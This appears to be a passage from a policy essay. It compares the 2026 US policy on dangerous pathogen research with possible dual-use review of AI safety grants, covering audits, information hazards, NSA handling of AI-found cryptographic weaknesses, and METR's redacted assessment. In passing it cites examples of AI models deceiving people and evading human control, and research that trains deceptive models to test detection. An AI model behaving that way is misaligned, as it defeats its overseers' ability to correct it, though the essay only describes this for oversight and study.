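3. The funding agency checks her attestation if it is considering the proposal, and also looks for covered research that other applicants have missed. It then asks her and the committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiments so that they don't become prohibited research. It can also include safeguards such as restricted access to the laboratory, better cybersecurity and a warning to journals before she submits a paper.
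4. A single review body for the whole government studies these documents and makes a recommendation to the agency. It should do so within 90 days if practicable, or within 30 days in an expedited review for a public health emergency or a critical national security need.
5. If the agency funds the project, she has to follow the plan. The university committee checks at least once a year that she is doing so and that the safeguards are still suitable. The agency must approve any changes to the plan.
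6. If at any time the work may meet the definition of dangerous research, she must stop immediately and notify the committee, the university's designated official and the agency within 24 hours.

The last step also applies to projects that the review body never saw. This matters because researchers can produce a more dangerous pathogen without intending to, and a review before funding can only cover results that someone has predicted.

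The policy is unclear about what a mitigation plan can achieve. It allows potentially dangerous research after review, but under its definition, a mitigation plan cannot be used to allow such research. The policy may mean that the researcher must redesign the project until it no longer has a realistic chance of a prohibited outcome. In that case, the review would mostly help find safer experiments, and few projects would go ahead as first proposed.

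The "independent third-party review body" is also less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund research will create it, and its members will include government officials as well as subject experts. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but GAO's stricter standard for effective oversight requires an overseer to be structurally separate from the organisations it oversees. According to Reason, creating a public body outside the departments that fund the research would take an act of Congress. Bills introduced in 2025 would create such a board and give it the final decision, whereas the 2026 body only makes recommendations.

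### Audits, penalties and publication

Each year the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers state that their work is not covered. At the maximum rate, a researcher who made four false attestations would have about a 68% chance of having at least one audited.

But the 25% audit rate is a maximum, and there is no minimum. If researchers filed 20,000 negative attestations in a year, auditing 25% would mean checking 5,000 proposals. The same experts would also have to review new projects within 90 days, so the actual audit rate may be much lower.

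Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies may hold a university responsible for its researcher's violation. Funding recipients must also agree that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This would make it easier for the government to sue them under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining federal money by deception.

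The five-year maximum penalty applies both to a deliberately false attestation and to a failure to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. Agencies can choose a lighter penalty, but a researcher could in principle lose her funding for an honest mistake about a vague definition. This gives her a good reason to report doubtful cases, but also a reason to avoid fields where they are common.

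The penalties depend on federal money. Institutions that receive it must also look for covered research funded by other sponsors and report it every year. Those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Purely computational research is prohibited only if it involves a foreign entity of concern.

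The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. Funding agencies also write annual reports, but send them to White House offices. Agencies will keep institutions' reports on privately funded work confidential where appropriate. Nobody has to publish an individual project's risk-benefit assessment.

Even so, this may be more than the public learned before. HHS had planned to identify the projects its 2017 panel approved, but the website that listed them is no longer active. HHS did not publish the panel's assessments or how many proposals researchers withdrew after a referral. It argued that confidentiality lets reviewers criticise proposals candidly. Publishing assessments can also expose a scientist's unpublished ideas or draw attention to a dangerous method.

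GAO thinks HHS could publish more without those drawbacks. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, GAO wants regular updates on the outcomes of risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of projects involving higher-risk pathogens. The new annual report should cover some of the outcomes. It doesn't have to include the total number of projects, and without that number readers can't tell how much research the reviewers examined.

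### Have the agencies met their deadlines?

The policy gave funding agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. As of 5 December, nothing public indicated whether they had met either deadline.

The second deadline is ambiguous. Another part of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue their implementation guidance, which would make it due on 16 January 2027, but in July NIH told researchers to expect it within 120 days (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

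The suspension from 2025 lasts until agencies have issued guidance and established the review body, so a delay doesn't leave the research unsupervised. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the flagged projects as paused. But a delay also prolongs the wait for projects suspended in June 2025 that the new body might find harmless or easy to make safe.

Universities must set up their committees, appoint the responsible officials and start annual training by 16 January. If guidance had arrived on 17 November, they would have had 60 days to put it into practice. For the 2014 policy they had a full year, according to NIH (2014). NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetic engineering to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

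### How the earlier systems performed

Between 2017 and September 2022, the HHS panel reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all from the same NIH institute. Two were projects from 2013 that had stopped during the funding pause, and the panel allowed them to continue. It judged the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve an enhanced pathogen.

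The third case shows that a review can lead to a safer project. The small total could mean either that such research is rare or that agencies seldom recognised it. The total isn't directly comparable with the 21 projects affected by the 2014 pause, so the difference doesn't show that agencies missed some. The pause covered particular viruses, whereas the 2017 definition required a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

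GAO found that HHS had no standard for deciding when an agency could "reasonably anticipate" an enhanced pathogen, so agencies might apply the rule differently and HHS might not see every proposal it should. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS write such a standard and publish more about its reviews. HHS had done neither by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). By contrast, HHS and other departments had implemented 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen research over the past decade.

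In 2023 NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, concluded that the 2017 definition was too narrow. Because it focused on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, reviewers could overlook other dangerous work. The board wanted to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. It also found that the government knew little about privately funded research that might cause a pandemic, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know.

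In one well-known case, people could agree on what scientists did and still disagree about whether anyone should have reviewed it, because the answer depended on a definition. NIH funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in which scientists combined parts of different viruses. Some critics argue that the 2014 pause and the 2017 review should both have applied. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly decided that neither rule applied.

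The quality of oversight also depends on the people who apply the rules. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days to discuss the policy due to start in May 2025. Participants supported its aims but found it long, repetitive and vague. One group heard that some people responsible for applying it "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also worried that universities would interpret the same rules differently, and pointed out that the government had provided no money for the extra work.

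The workshop shows that experienced staff expected to disagree about which projects the policy covered, and the rest of the policy depends on that judgement. It can't show how often universities would have made mistakes, because the organisers invited the participants and nobody had yet tried to run the policy.

Gillum and colleagues review studies of general laboratory safety that suggest why even a clear rule might fail. Basbug and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers with high standing in their institutions often resist safety requirements. Gray and Silbey found that relationships and organisational status influence whether people follow a rule in substance or only on paper. Evans and Silbey found that researchers may ignore rules they consider impractical, even when they don't intend to take risks. These findings suggest that a university committee may find it hardest to challenge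 its most successful scientists, who may also run some of the largest projects. The findings don't show how many researchers have failed to report dual-use work.

### Objections to the 2026 policy

Many critics expect the ban to leave the country less prepared for a pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy would shut down broad categories of research and "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection specialist Shahbaz Salehi argues that researchers must keep studying the most dangerous pathogens to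 prevent outbreaks. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asks what gap another oversight committee would fill.

The government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, including vaccines and treatments against biological weapons. Reviewers are also supposed to weigh a project's possible contribution to such products against its dangers. This answers part of the objection, but many critics are worried about basic research that might lead to a vaccine years later, because nobody can identify the product that would justify the risk when the research is being reviewed.

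How much the country would lose depends on how useful the prohibited research is, and experts disagree about that. GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed eight specialists for its 2026 report. Seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge. Four said it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, and four disagreed. One of the sceptics pointed out that a mutation made in a laboratory may never occur in nature, and that companies develop vaccines in response to threats that have already appeared in nature.

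The specialists agreed more about the risks. Seven of the eight said such research could threaten safety or security, and the published sources broadly agreed. But none of those sources identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from it. Some raised the possibility that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory accident, and one specialist considered this proven beyond reasonable doubt. The argument for a ban therefore rests mainly on how bad a single accident could be. The benefits cited against a ban are also uncertain, and eight interviews are too few to resolve the uncertainty about either the risks or the benefits.

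The other main complaint is that the wording is vague. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says that the ways officials might implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Another scientist in the article believes the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

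ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the preparedness office at HHS, instead describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The rules are easier to find in one policy than in four. Defining "has the potential" also improves on the 2017 framework, which left each agency to interpret "reasonably anticipated". But the most important boundary, between research that agencies may and may not fund, still depends on "substantial risk", which the policy doesn't define.

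The policy is also unclear on simpler questions, such as which institutions need a review committee. One section requires a five-member committee only if an institution proposes or supports federally funded research with dangerous potential, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life-sciences funding. A small college with a single federal grant to study garden plants might reasonably conclude from the first section that it needs no committee, and from the second that it must set one up by 16 January.

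The law firm Butler Snow, in *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, advises institutions to start preparing without waiting for guidance, because they will have to evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life-sciences research. Most of the projects they evaluate will be harmless. Without a list of agents, the policy can cover a pathogen that nobody has thought to list, but researchers can no longer rule out a project just by checking its agents against a list.

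## Which parts of biology's system could be adapted to AI?

Some people who want to apply biology's rules on dual-use research to AI want to oversee work that could help someone cause biological harm, such as training a model to design viruses. Others want to oversee AI research because it makes models more capable in general. Most published proposals are about misuse, so they offer less help with capabilities externalities than their titles suggest.

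A biosecurity panel and a test of general capability would catch different projects. Suppose one team trains a model on viral genomes until it can predict which mutations defeat a vaccine. The model is no better at coding or reasoning than before, so a test of general capability would not flag it. Another team trains a chatbot to admit when it is unsure and discovers that the method halves the cost of training. A biosecurity panel would have no reason to review that project.

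There is some overlap because, as Ren and colleagues found, more capable models also know more of the biology that is useful for weapons. But if a misuse panel therefore treated every general gain as a small step towards misuse, it would have to review nearly all AI research and would have less time for the virus model.

### From pathogens to language models

The most direct attempt to extend DURC to AI comes from two researchers at the French research centre CEA-Saclay. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, begin by rejecting the broadest meaning of "dual use", which would cover kitchen knives. They look for a potential for large-scale harm. They then take seven categories of worrying experiment that NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, listed in 2007, and rewrite each one for language models. Four of them show how the translation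 works:

| Category in biology | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Disrupts immunity or the effect of a vaccine | Models improve faster than countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Cheap models allow more people to carry out attacks such as targeted phishing |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | People rely more on AI-generated text, so abuse does more damage |
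| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models acquire new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

These are all routes to misuse or accidental harm. The last comes closest to general capability, but even there the concern is the harm a new ability makes possible.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful generative AI, including language models, belongs under DURC. This conclusion is too broad. In biology, each category describes what an experiment does to a particular agent, so a committee can tell a risky proposal from a safe one. The AI versions of these categories mostly describe language models as a whole. A project that makes a model cheaper to run and one that teaches it to refuse scams both involve a technology that criminals use for phishing, so the categories give a committee little help in treating them differently.

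That may matter less to Grinbaum and Adomaitis than it would to a funder, because they see much of the value of the DURC label as symbolic and political. They don't want to prohibit the research. Their practical recommendations include running standard tests for deliberate abuse and having independent testers try to make models cause harm, with the results published alongside the model. Developers could do this without the label.

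They also warn that DURC guidance had little lasting effect on biology. One reason was that it asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Computer scientists would find that wording no easier to apply than biologists did.

A narrower approach starts from what biologists already know about making dangerous pathogens. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, say that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague and leaves out accidents. They would ask whether the model makes large-scale harm meaningfully more likely, whatever the user intends, for example by making it much easier or quicker to do work that could start a new pandemic in people, animals or plants. Developers would test for this before releasing the model.

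Pannu and colleagues take a National Academies panel's 2018 list of barriers and match each one with AI abilities that might lower it. One barrier to making a virus more dangerous is that its important traits are complex and hard to engineer, so a model that could work out how to produce them deserves attention. This is a good basis for a test because specialists already know which steps are difficult.

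Nobody has an equivalent list for general capabilities. Researchers disagree even about which past improvements mattered most, as the disputes over algorithmic progress show. The boundaries are unsettled even in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that developers and policymakers still have no clear, consistently applied view of which model capabilities create the greatest biological risk.

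### Later proposals

Several later proposals would review something other than a finished biological model, but they still mainly address misuse. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system for reporting dangerous abilities in AI models. It notes that "dual-use" capability has no standard definition and borrows a description from a since-revoked 2023 US executive order. The order's examples include making it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons and helping a model evade human control through deception.

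*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes controls on newly created biological data that could be misused. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), about AI systems that carry out research, recommends dual-use review by institutions and human approval for high-risk experiments. It also warns that human review "may become perfunctory", which is a particular danger if AI systems propose experiments faster than people can read them.

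*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes a system that comes closer to reviewing safety research itself. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people in order to test ways of catching the deception. The proposal sorts research on deceptive AI into risk levels, with safeguards matched to each level. University ethics boards would flag such projects for classification, and researchers would classify their own work when submitting papers to conferences.

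Biology's scheme is a useful precedent for asking safety researchers to assess a hazard in their own work. This could work for deception, because a researcher usually knows whether she is training a model to deceive. General capability is harder to foresee, because she is less likely to know in advance that the same training will improve the model's coding.

### Research that stays on a computer

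The U.S. Government's 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing software and even designing new forms of biological agent, unless it involves an entity of concern. This means a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a security risk. The policy applies once a researcher plans in a proposal to create or modify an agent that would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research. A researcher could therefore use a model to design a vaccine-resistant virus, but would face a review or a ban if she proposed to make it.

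The main argument for drawing the line there is that a design on a computer can't infect anyone. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, as a critical control point. The evidence they review suggests that laboratory work is still a substantial barrier. In a randomized study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, however, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

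The main argument against the exemption is that information can be dangerous before anyone enters a laboratory. Pannu and colleagues point out that a published design is a blueprint for anyone who can avoid the checks on DNA orders. In an example from chemistry, researchers reversed the objective of a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules, so that it searched for them instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates.

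Because of the exemption, the policy offers almost no precedent for AI safety research. A typical safety grant pays for work done entirely on a computer. If a funder replaced "biological agent" with "AI model" and changed nothing else, the exemption would cover nearly every project.

The closest thing in AI to making the virus is probably a large training run, in which a company uses a published method to build a more capable model. Such a run requires many chips, which makes it a natural place for a check. But it happens at the company, perhaps two years after the grant ends. A funder that wants to act earlier has to review the idea itself, and in biology the US government has so far chosen not to prohibit work at that stage. That exemption may not last, because the government plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are developing together.

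### Testing the policy on a safety grant

In an invented case, a foundation gives $500,000 to a nonprofit with four staff. They will train models to point out weak steps in their own reasoning, so that human reviewers can catch deception more easily. The method might also make the models' answers more accurate, or make training cheaper. Seven parts of the biology policy could apply to this grant:

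| Part of the policy | Nearest thing in AI | Would it work for the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Company thresholds for dangerous abilities | For deciding who reports, but not whom to ban |
| Attestation | Certified grant reports and conference checklists | Yes, if it covers tests already done |
| Institutional review | University ethics boards and Stanford's review | Rarely, for a small organisation |
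| Outside review | Evaluators working with AI companies | Only for exceptional projects |
| Audit of "not covered" claims | Other researchers repeating published tests | Yes, and more easily than in biology |
| Publication advice | Showing drafts to trusted colleagues | Only before the first public release |
| Loss of funding | A funder refusing to renew a grant | For dishonesty, but it won't reach most AI companies |

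The definition of concerning outcomes is the hardest part to adapt. There is almost no market for a virus that resists vaccines, so biologists can treat that outcome as a warning sign. But AI companies sell more capable models, and their customers usually want them, so a rule against general capability gains would be a rule against the industry's main product.

The biology definition requires both a specified outcome and the potential for serious consequences for society. A funder could adapt the outcome requirement to AI, for example by covering any method with a compute-equivalent gain of at least 1.25. But Christiano, Soares and Hendrycks disagree about the consequences. A funder can ask every grantee who meets the threshold to report it without resolving that disagreement, but would have to take a position on it to justify a ban.

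AI companies have their own thresholds, but use them for another purpose. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and planned to limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Such a threshold applies to one kind of harm and to a model that already exists, so it wouldn't help the foundation decide whether the nonprofit's idea needs a closer look.

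AI also has no equivalent of the list of agents in biology's older policies. A funder could list methods, such as reinforcement learning, but the same method can train a model to be honest or to write code. An AI scheme would therefore have the same drawback as the 2026 policy, which also has no list.

### Attestation, review and audit

Under the biology policy, a researcher attests before she applies for money. At that stage, the nonprofit's staff couldn't honestly promise that their method won't make answers more accurate, because they haven't tried it yet. They could give a prediction, then later sign a statement listing the models they tested, the tests they ran and every result. Someone else can check that statement, and if it is false, the staff were careless or dishonest, whereas a wrong prediction may be an honest mistake.

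Institutional review would be difficult for such a small group. Biology's system requires a five-member committee, and the group has only four employees, all of whom depend on the grant. Universities have long had biosafety committees that can help with the new biology policy. Their ethics boards are less suited to reviewing AI research, since they may have no member who can judge a training method. Large AI companies have the expertise, but their staff have a stake in the result.

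Several funders could instead share an outside panel, as federal agencies will do in biology. The main problem would be that a review could last longer than the head start it was meant to examine. The biology panel aims to finish within 90 days, but at the average rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, the field would match a method with a gain of 1.25 in six or seven weeks. A panel would therefore make sense only for rare projects with a much larger possible effect.

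If the panel excluded anyone with a conflict of interest, as biology's system does, it would lose many of the best-informed candidates because they work for AI companies.

AI has an advantage over biology in auditing. An auditor checking a biologist's claim that her work is not covered has to judge from the proposal, because repeating the experiment might be slow, expensive or dangerous. If an AI safety nonprofit keeps copies of its models from before and after training, an auditor can run the same coding and reasoning tests on both. A funder with 60 grants and an audit rate of 25% would have to check 15 pairs of models. Selecting grants at random would give every grantee a reason to be careful, even though most would never be audited.

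An audit like this would still miss effects that appear only in larger models or in other people's later work.

### Could a language model choose what to check?

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) report an early test of automated screening in biology in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They collected 52,713 preprints (papers posted before formal peer review) from the biology server bioRxiv and searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, certain laboratory techniques and policy terms. This search left 2,361 papers, and they took the most recent 1,000.

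GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, based on its title and abstract. Nine criteria concerned DURC, three concerned pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five concerned sensitive details such as production methods. The researchers ran the scoring three times with the criteria in different orders and flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

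| Criteria | Papers flagged out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Any of the nine DURC criteria | 114 (11.4%) |
| Any of the three pandemic criteria | 142 (14.2%) |
| Any of the five criteria on sensitive details | 53 (5.3%) |
| At least one of all 17 | 232 (23.2%) |

The 11.4% is a share of papers that had already matched a keyword. If the same rate held for all 2,361 of those papers, about 270 would be flagged for DURC, or roughly 0.5% of the original collection. A flag also doesn't mean anyone did something wrong. One flagged preprint studied how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which is useful for preventing pandemics.

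No group of experts checked the model's flags on a large scale, so the study can't give rates of false alarms or missed papers. Sharma and colleagues did compare the keyword-matched papers, which had an average score of 1.16, with two control groups. Random biology preprints that had failed the keyword search averaged 0.02, and random preprints from a server that mostly covers other sciences averaged 0.001. The model can therefore distinguish virus research from unrelated work, but that is much easier than distinguishing dangerous virus research from the ordinary kind.

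The researchers also measured how consistent the scores were, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. A common rule is to require at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's values ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and about half of the 17 criteria reached 0.67. Even consistent scores can be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake three times.

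The scores depended heavily on the model. A second model, gpt-oss:120b, gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of only 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. The paper also describes two DURC criteria inconsistently. For example, it calls one criterion "altered host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility" in another, which makes it hard to know what the most common flags mean.

A safety funder might still want a tool like this to choose which grants to audit. Suppose 10 of 200 grants have a substantial capability effect, and a tool catches eight of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the rest. Auditors would check 27 grants instead of 200. If the tool wrongly flagged half of the rest, they would check 103. Without measured error rates, the funder can't know how much auditing the tool would save.

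AI papers pose another problem, because an abstract contains only what the researchers knew and chose to mention. An abstract about induction heads would not show that others would later use the finding to test cheaper designs. A screening tool would be better at finding contradictions. If a grantee denied any capability effect and then advertised cheaper training in an abstract, even a fairly crude tool could detect the mismatch.

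### Publication and penalties

Biology's rules on publication are mild. Under the 2026 policy, researchers have to describe their precautions if a journal asks authors to identify covered work, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. Editors have some influence because many biologists still need a journal's approval, but AI researchers often post a paper and its code online before any editor has seen them.

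Anyone can copy the idea behind a published AI training method at no cost. The idea may fit in one sentence, such as "reward each correct step of the reasoning, not just the final answer". By contrast, someone who reads how to alter a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Using a training method in the largest models takes a great deal of computing power, so only a few companies can gain the most from it, but those companies employ people who read the literature closely.

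Partial restrictions have a poor record. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses known to infect people out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

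Sharma and colleagues suggest that journals could keep abstracts open but limit detailed methods to verified researchers. A safety funder could try something similar for an unusually large capability gain, much as Hobbhahn and Chan suggest showing risky interpretability results to trusted people first. The grantee would have to ask before posting anything. For ordinary results, the restriction would probably do more harm than good, because other safety researchers need the details to check and use the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* gives the same warning about excessive secrecy in biology.

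The threat of losing funding works in biology because universities depend on federal grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the major developers of language models don't depend on them, so they don't face the same pressure. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes a similar gap in biology, where many earlier rules bound only government grantees and relied on voluntary commitments from much of the private sector. The U.S. Government acknowledges in its 2026 policy that it would need further legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work.

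In AI the gap is much larger, because private companies fund most frontier development. The foundation could stop funding the four-person nonprofit, but it has no such power over the company that turns the nonprofit's method into a more capable product. A penalty for capability gains would therefore fall on the people who did the least to spread them, and other grantees would learn to keep quiet. A penalty for hiding or inventing test results is easier to defend, since it doesn't punish anyone for an unexpected discovery.

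### An improvised system for code-breaking

In late 2026, AI companies and the US government had to oversee dangerous AI research without a policy written for it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

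This is a case of misuse risk. Anthropic had treated less dangerous results differently in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published the details because neither attack affected any system in use. In effect, it applied an outcome definition by asking whether a discovery threatened cryptography that people rely on.

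That question is easier to answer than whether a method raises general capabilities too much, because an attack on a cipher either works or doesn't, and a specialist can check. The government could also tell people how to respond. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December, three US offices announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posing no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects government communications and breaks other countries' codes, urged operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption standards, which resist quantum computers and don't share the weaknesses.

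Reports differ on whether the government also stopped the research. The joint statement announced no pause. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a reprinted Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

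VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and compares its role to "a secret regulatory regime". He considers the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive. Its speed was an advantage, since the biology policy took more than 14 months to write. But outsiders can't tell what rule the NSA applied, how many findings it saw or whether it treated the companies alike. Even a modest annual report, like the one biology's review body must publish, would answer some of these questions.

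The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers the public may help it read foreign messages. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the civilian standards agency NIST should speak for the government instead, and that cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to talk. He considers it unwise to tell AI companies to stop such research and doubts that telling them would work.

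*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) made a related argument the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company selling encryption products, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to fix those systems. She opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks and other countries may make the same discoveries anyway.

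Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her point about rediscovery and suggests that secrecy will help for only a limited time. Even a few months are useful here, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, and others can do the same.

A general capability gain has no equivalent repair. If the foundation asked its nonprofit to withhold a cheaper training method for six months, no one could use that time to replace what the method had made unsafe. The delay might still help if another group used it to finish a particular safeguard, so the foundation should be able to name both the group and the safeguard before asking for a delay.

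## What should a report contain, and could reporting itself do harm?

A funder that collects honest reports will have a list of the safety methods that make AI more capable or cheaper to train. AI companies would find that list useful, so the funder has to decide who may read the reports before it decides what they should contain.

### How a true report can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways that spreading true information can cause harm. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be enough for someone with the skills to work out the details. Drawing attention to an idea can also raise the risk, even if the idea is already public, because someone looking for a way to do harm would otherwise have many possibilities to search through.

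The main hazard of a report on capability effects is that it draws attention to the methods that improve capabilities. The safety paper has usually made the idea public already, often with the code. Suppose a company wonders whether any of 200 published safety methods would cut its training costs, and a proper test of each costs $50,000. Testing them all would cost $10 million. If a funder publishes a list of the five that reduced costs, the company can test those for $250,000. Honest denials also help the company, because if 150 grantees publish statements that their methods save nothing, it has only 50 left to test.

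Reporting does less harm if companies are already good at finding useful research. The largest developers can try a promising method without waiting for a funder's list. The list would be more useful to smaller developers and to anyone looking for effects that the original paper doesn't make obvious, as with the research on induction heads.

Hiding a result can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. A funder that publishes 59 reports and withholds the sixtieth shows everyone which project to investigate. It would do better to handle each kind of information the same way for every project, for example by keeping all its measurements of training cost confidential, including the many that show no change.

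Bostrom deliberately leaves open how serious such harms are compared with the benefits of information. His categories help a funder see what a report might reveal, but they don't settle whether to withhold it.

### Two organisations that chose secrecy

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Soares then led, made its new research private by default. Staff would publish a result only after deciding they had a good reason to. Two years later MIRI reported that this research had gone more slowly than it had hoped, and began looking for other approaches. By 2024 it had moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

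Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published a policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy classed each project as secret, private or public, and allowed only named people to know about a secret project. The company still published some of its interpretability research later that year.

Neither case shows whether secrecy slowed AI progress. Outsiders can't assess the effect of results they have never seen, and MIRI's research might have disappointed its staff just as much if they had published all of it. The harm from secrecy is easier to see, because other researchers could not correct the private work or build on it, and donors had to judge much of it by their trust in the people doing it. A confidential report to a funder would at least let somebody outside the organisation see the work.

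### What Anthropic let METR publish

The clearest recent example of this problem is METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

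Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a good deal of supporting data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

| What METR estimated | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's recent rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
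| Growth in Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025, compared with its earlier growth | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The comparison when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | A majority, perhaps 80% |

The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They can check the calculations based on the capability index, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest, which METR acknowledges is more trust than would be ideal.

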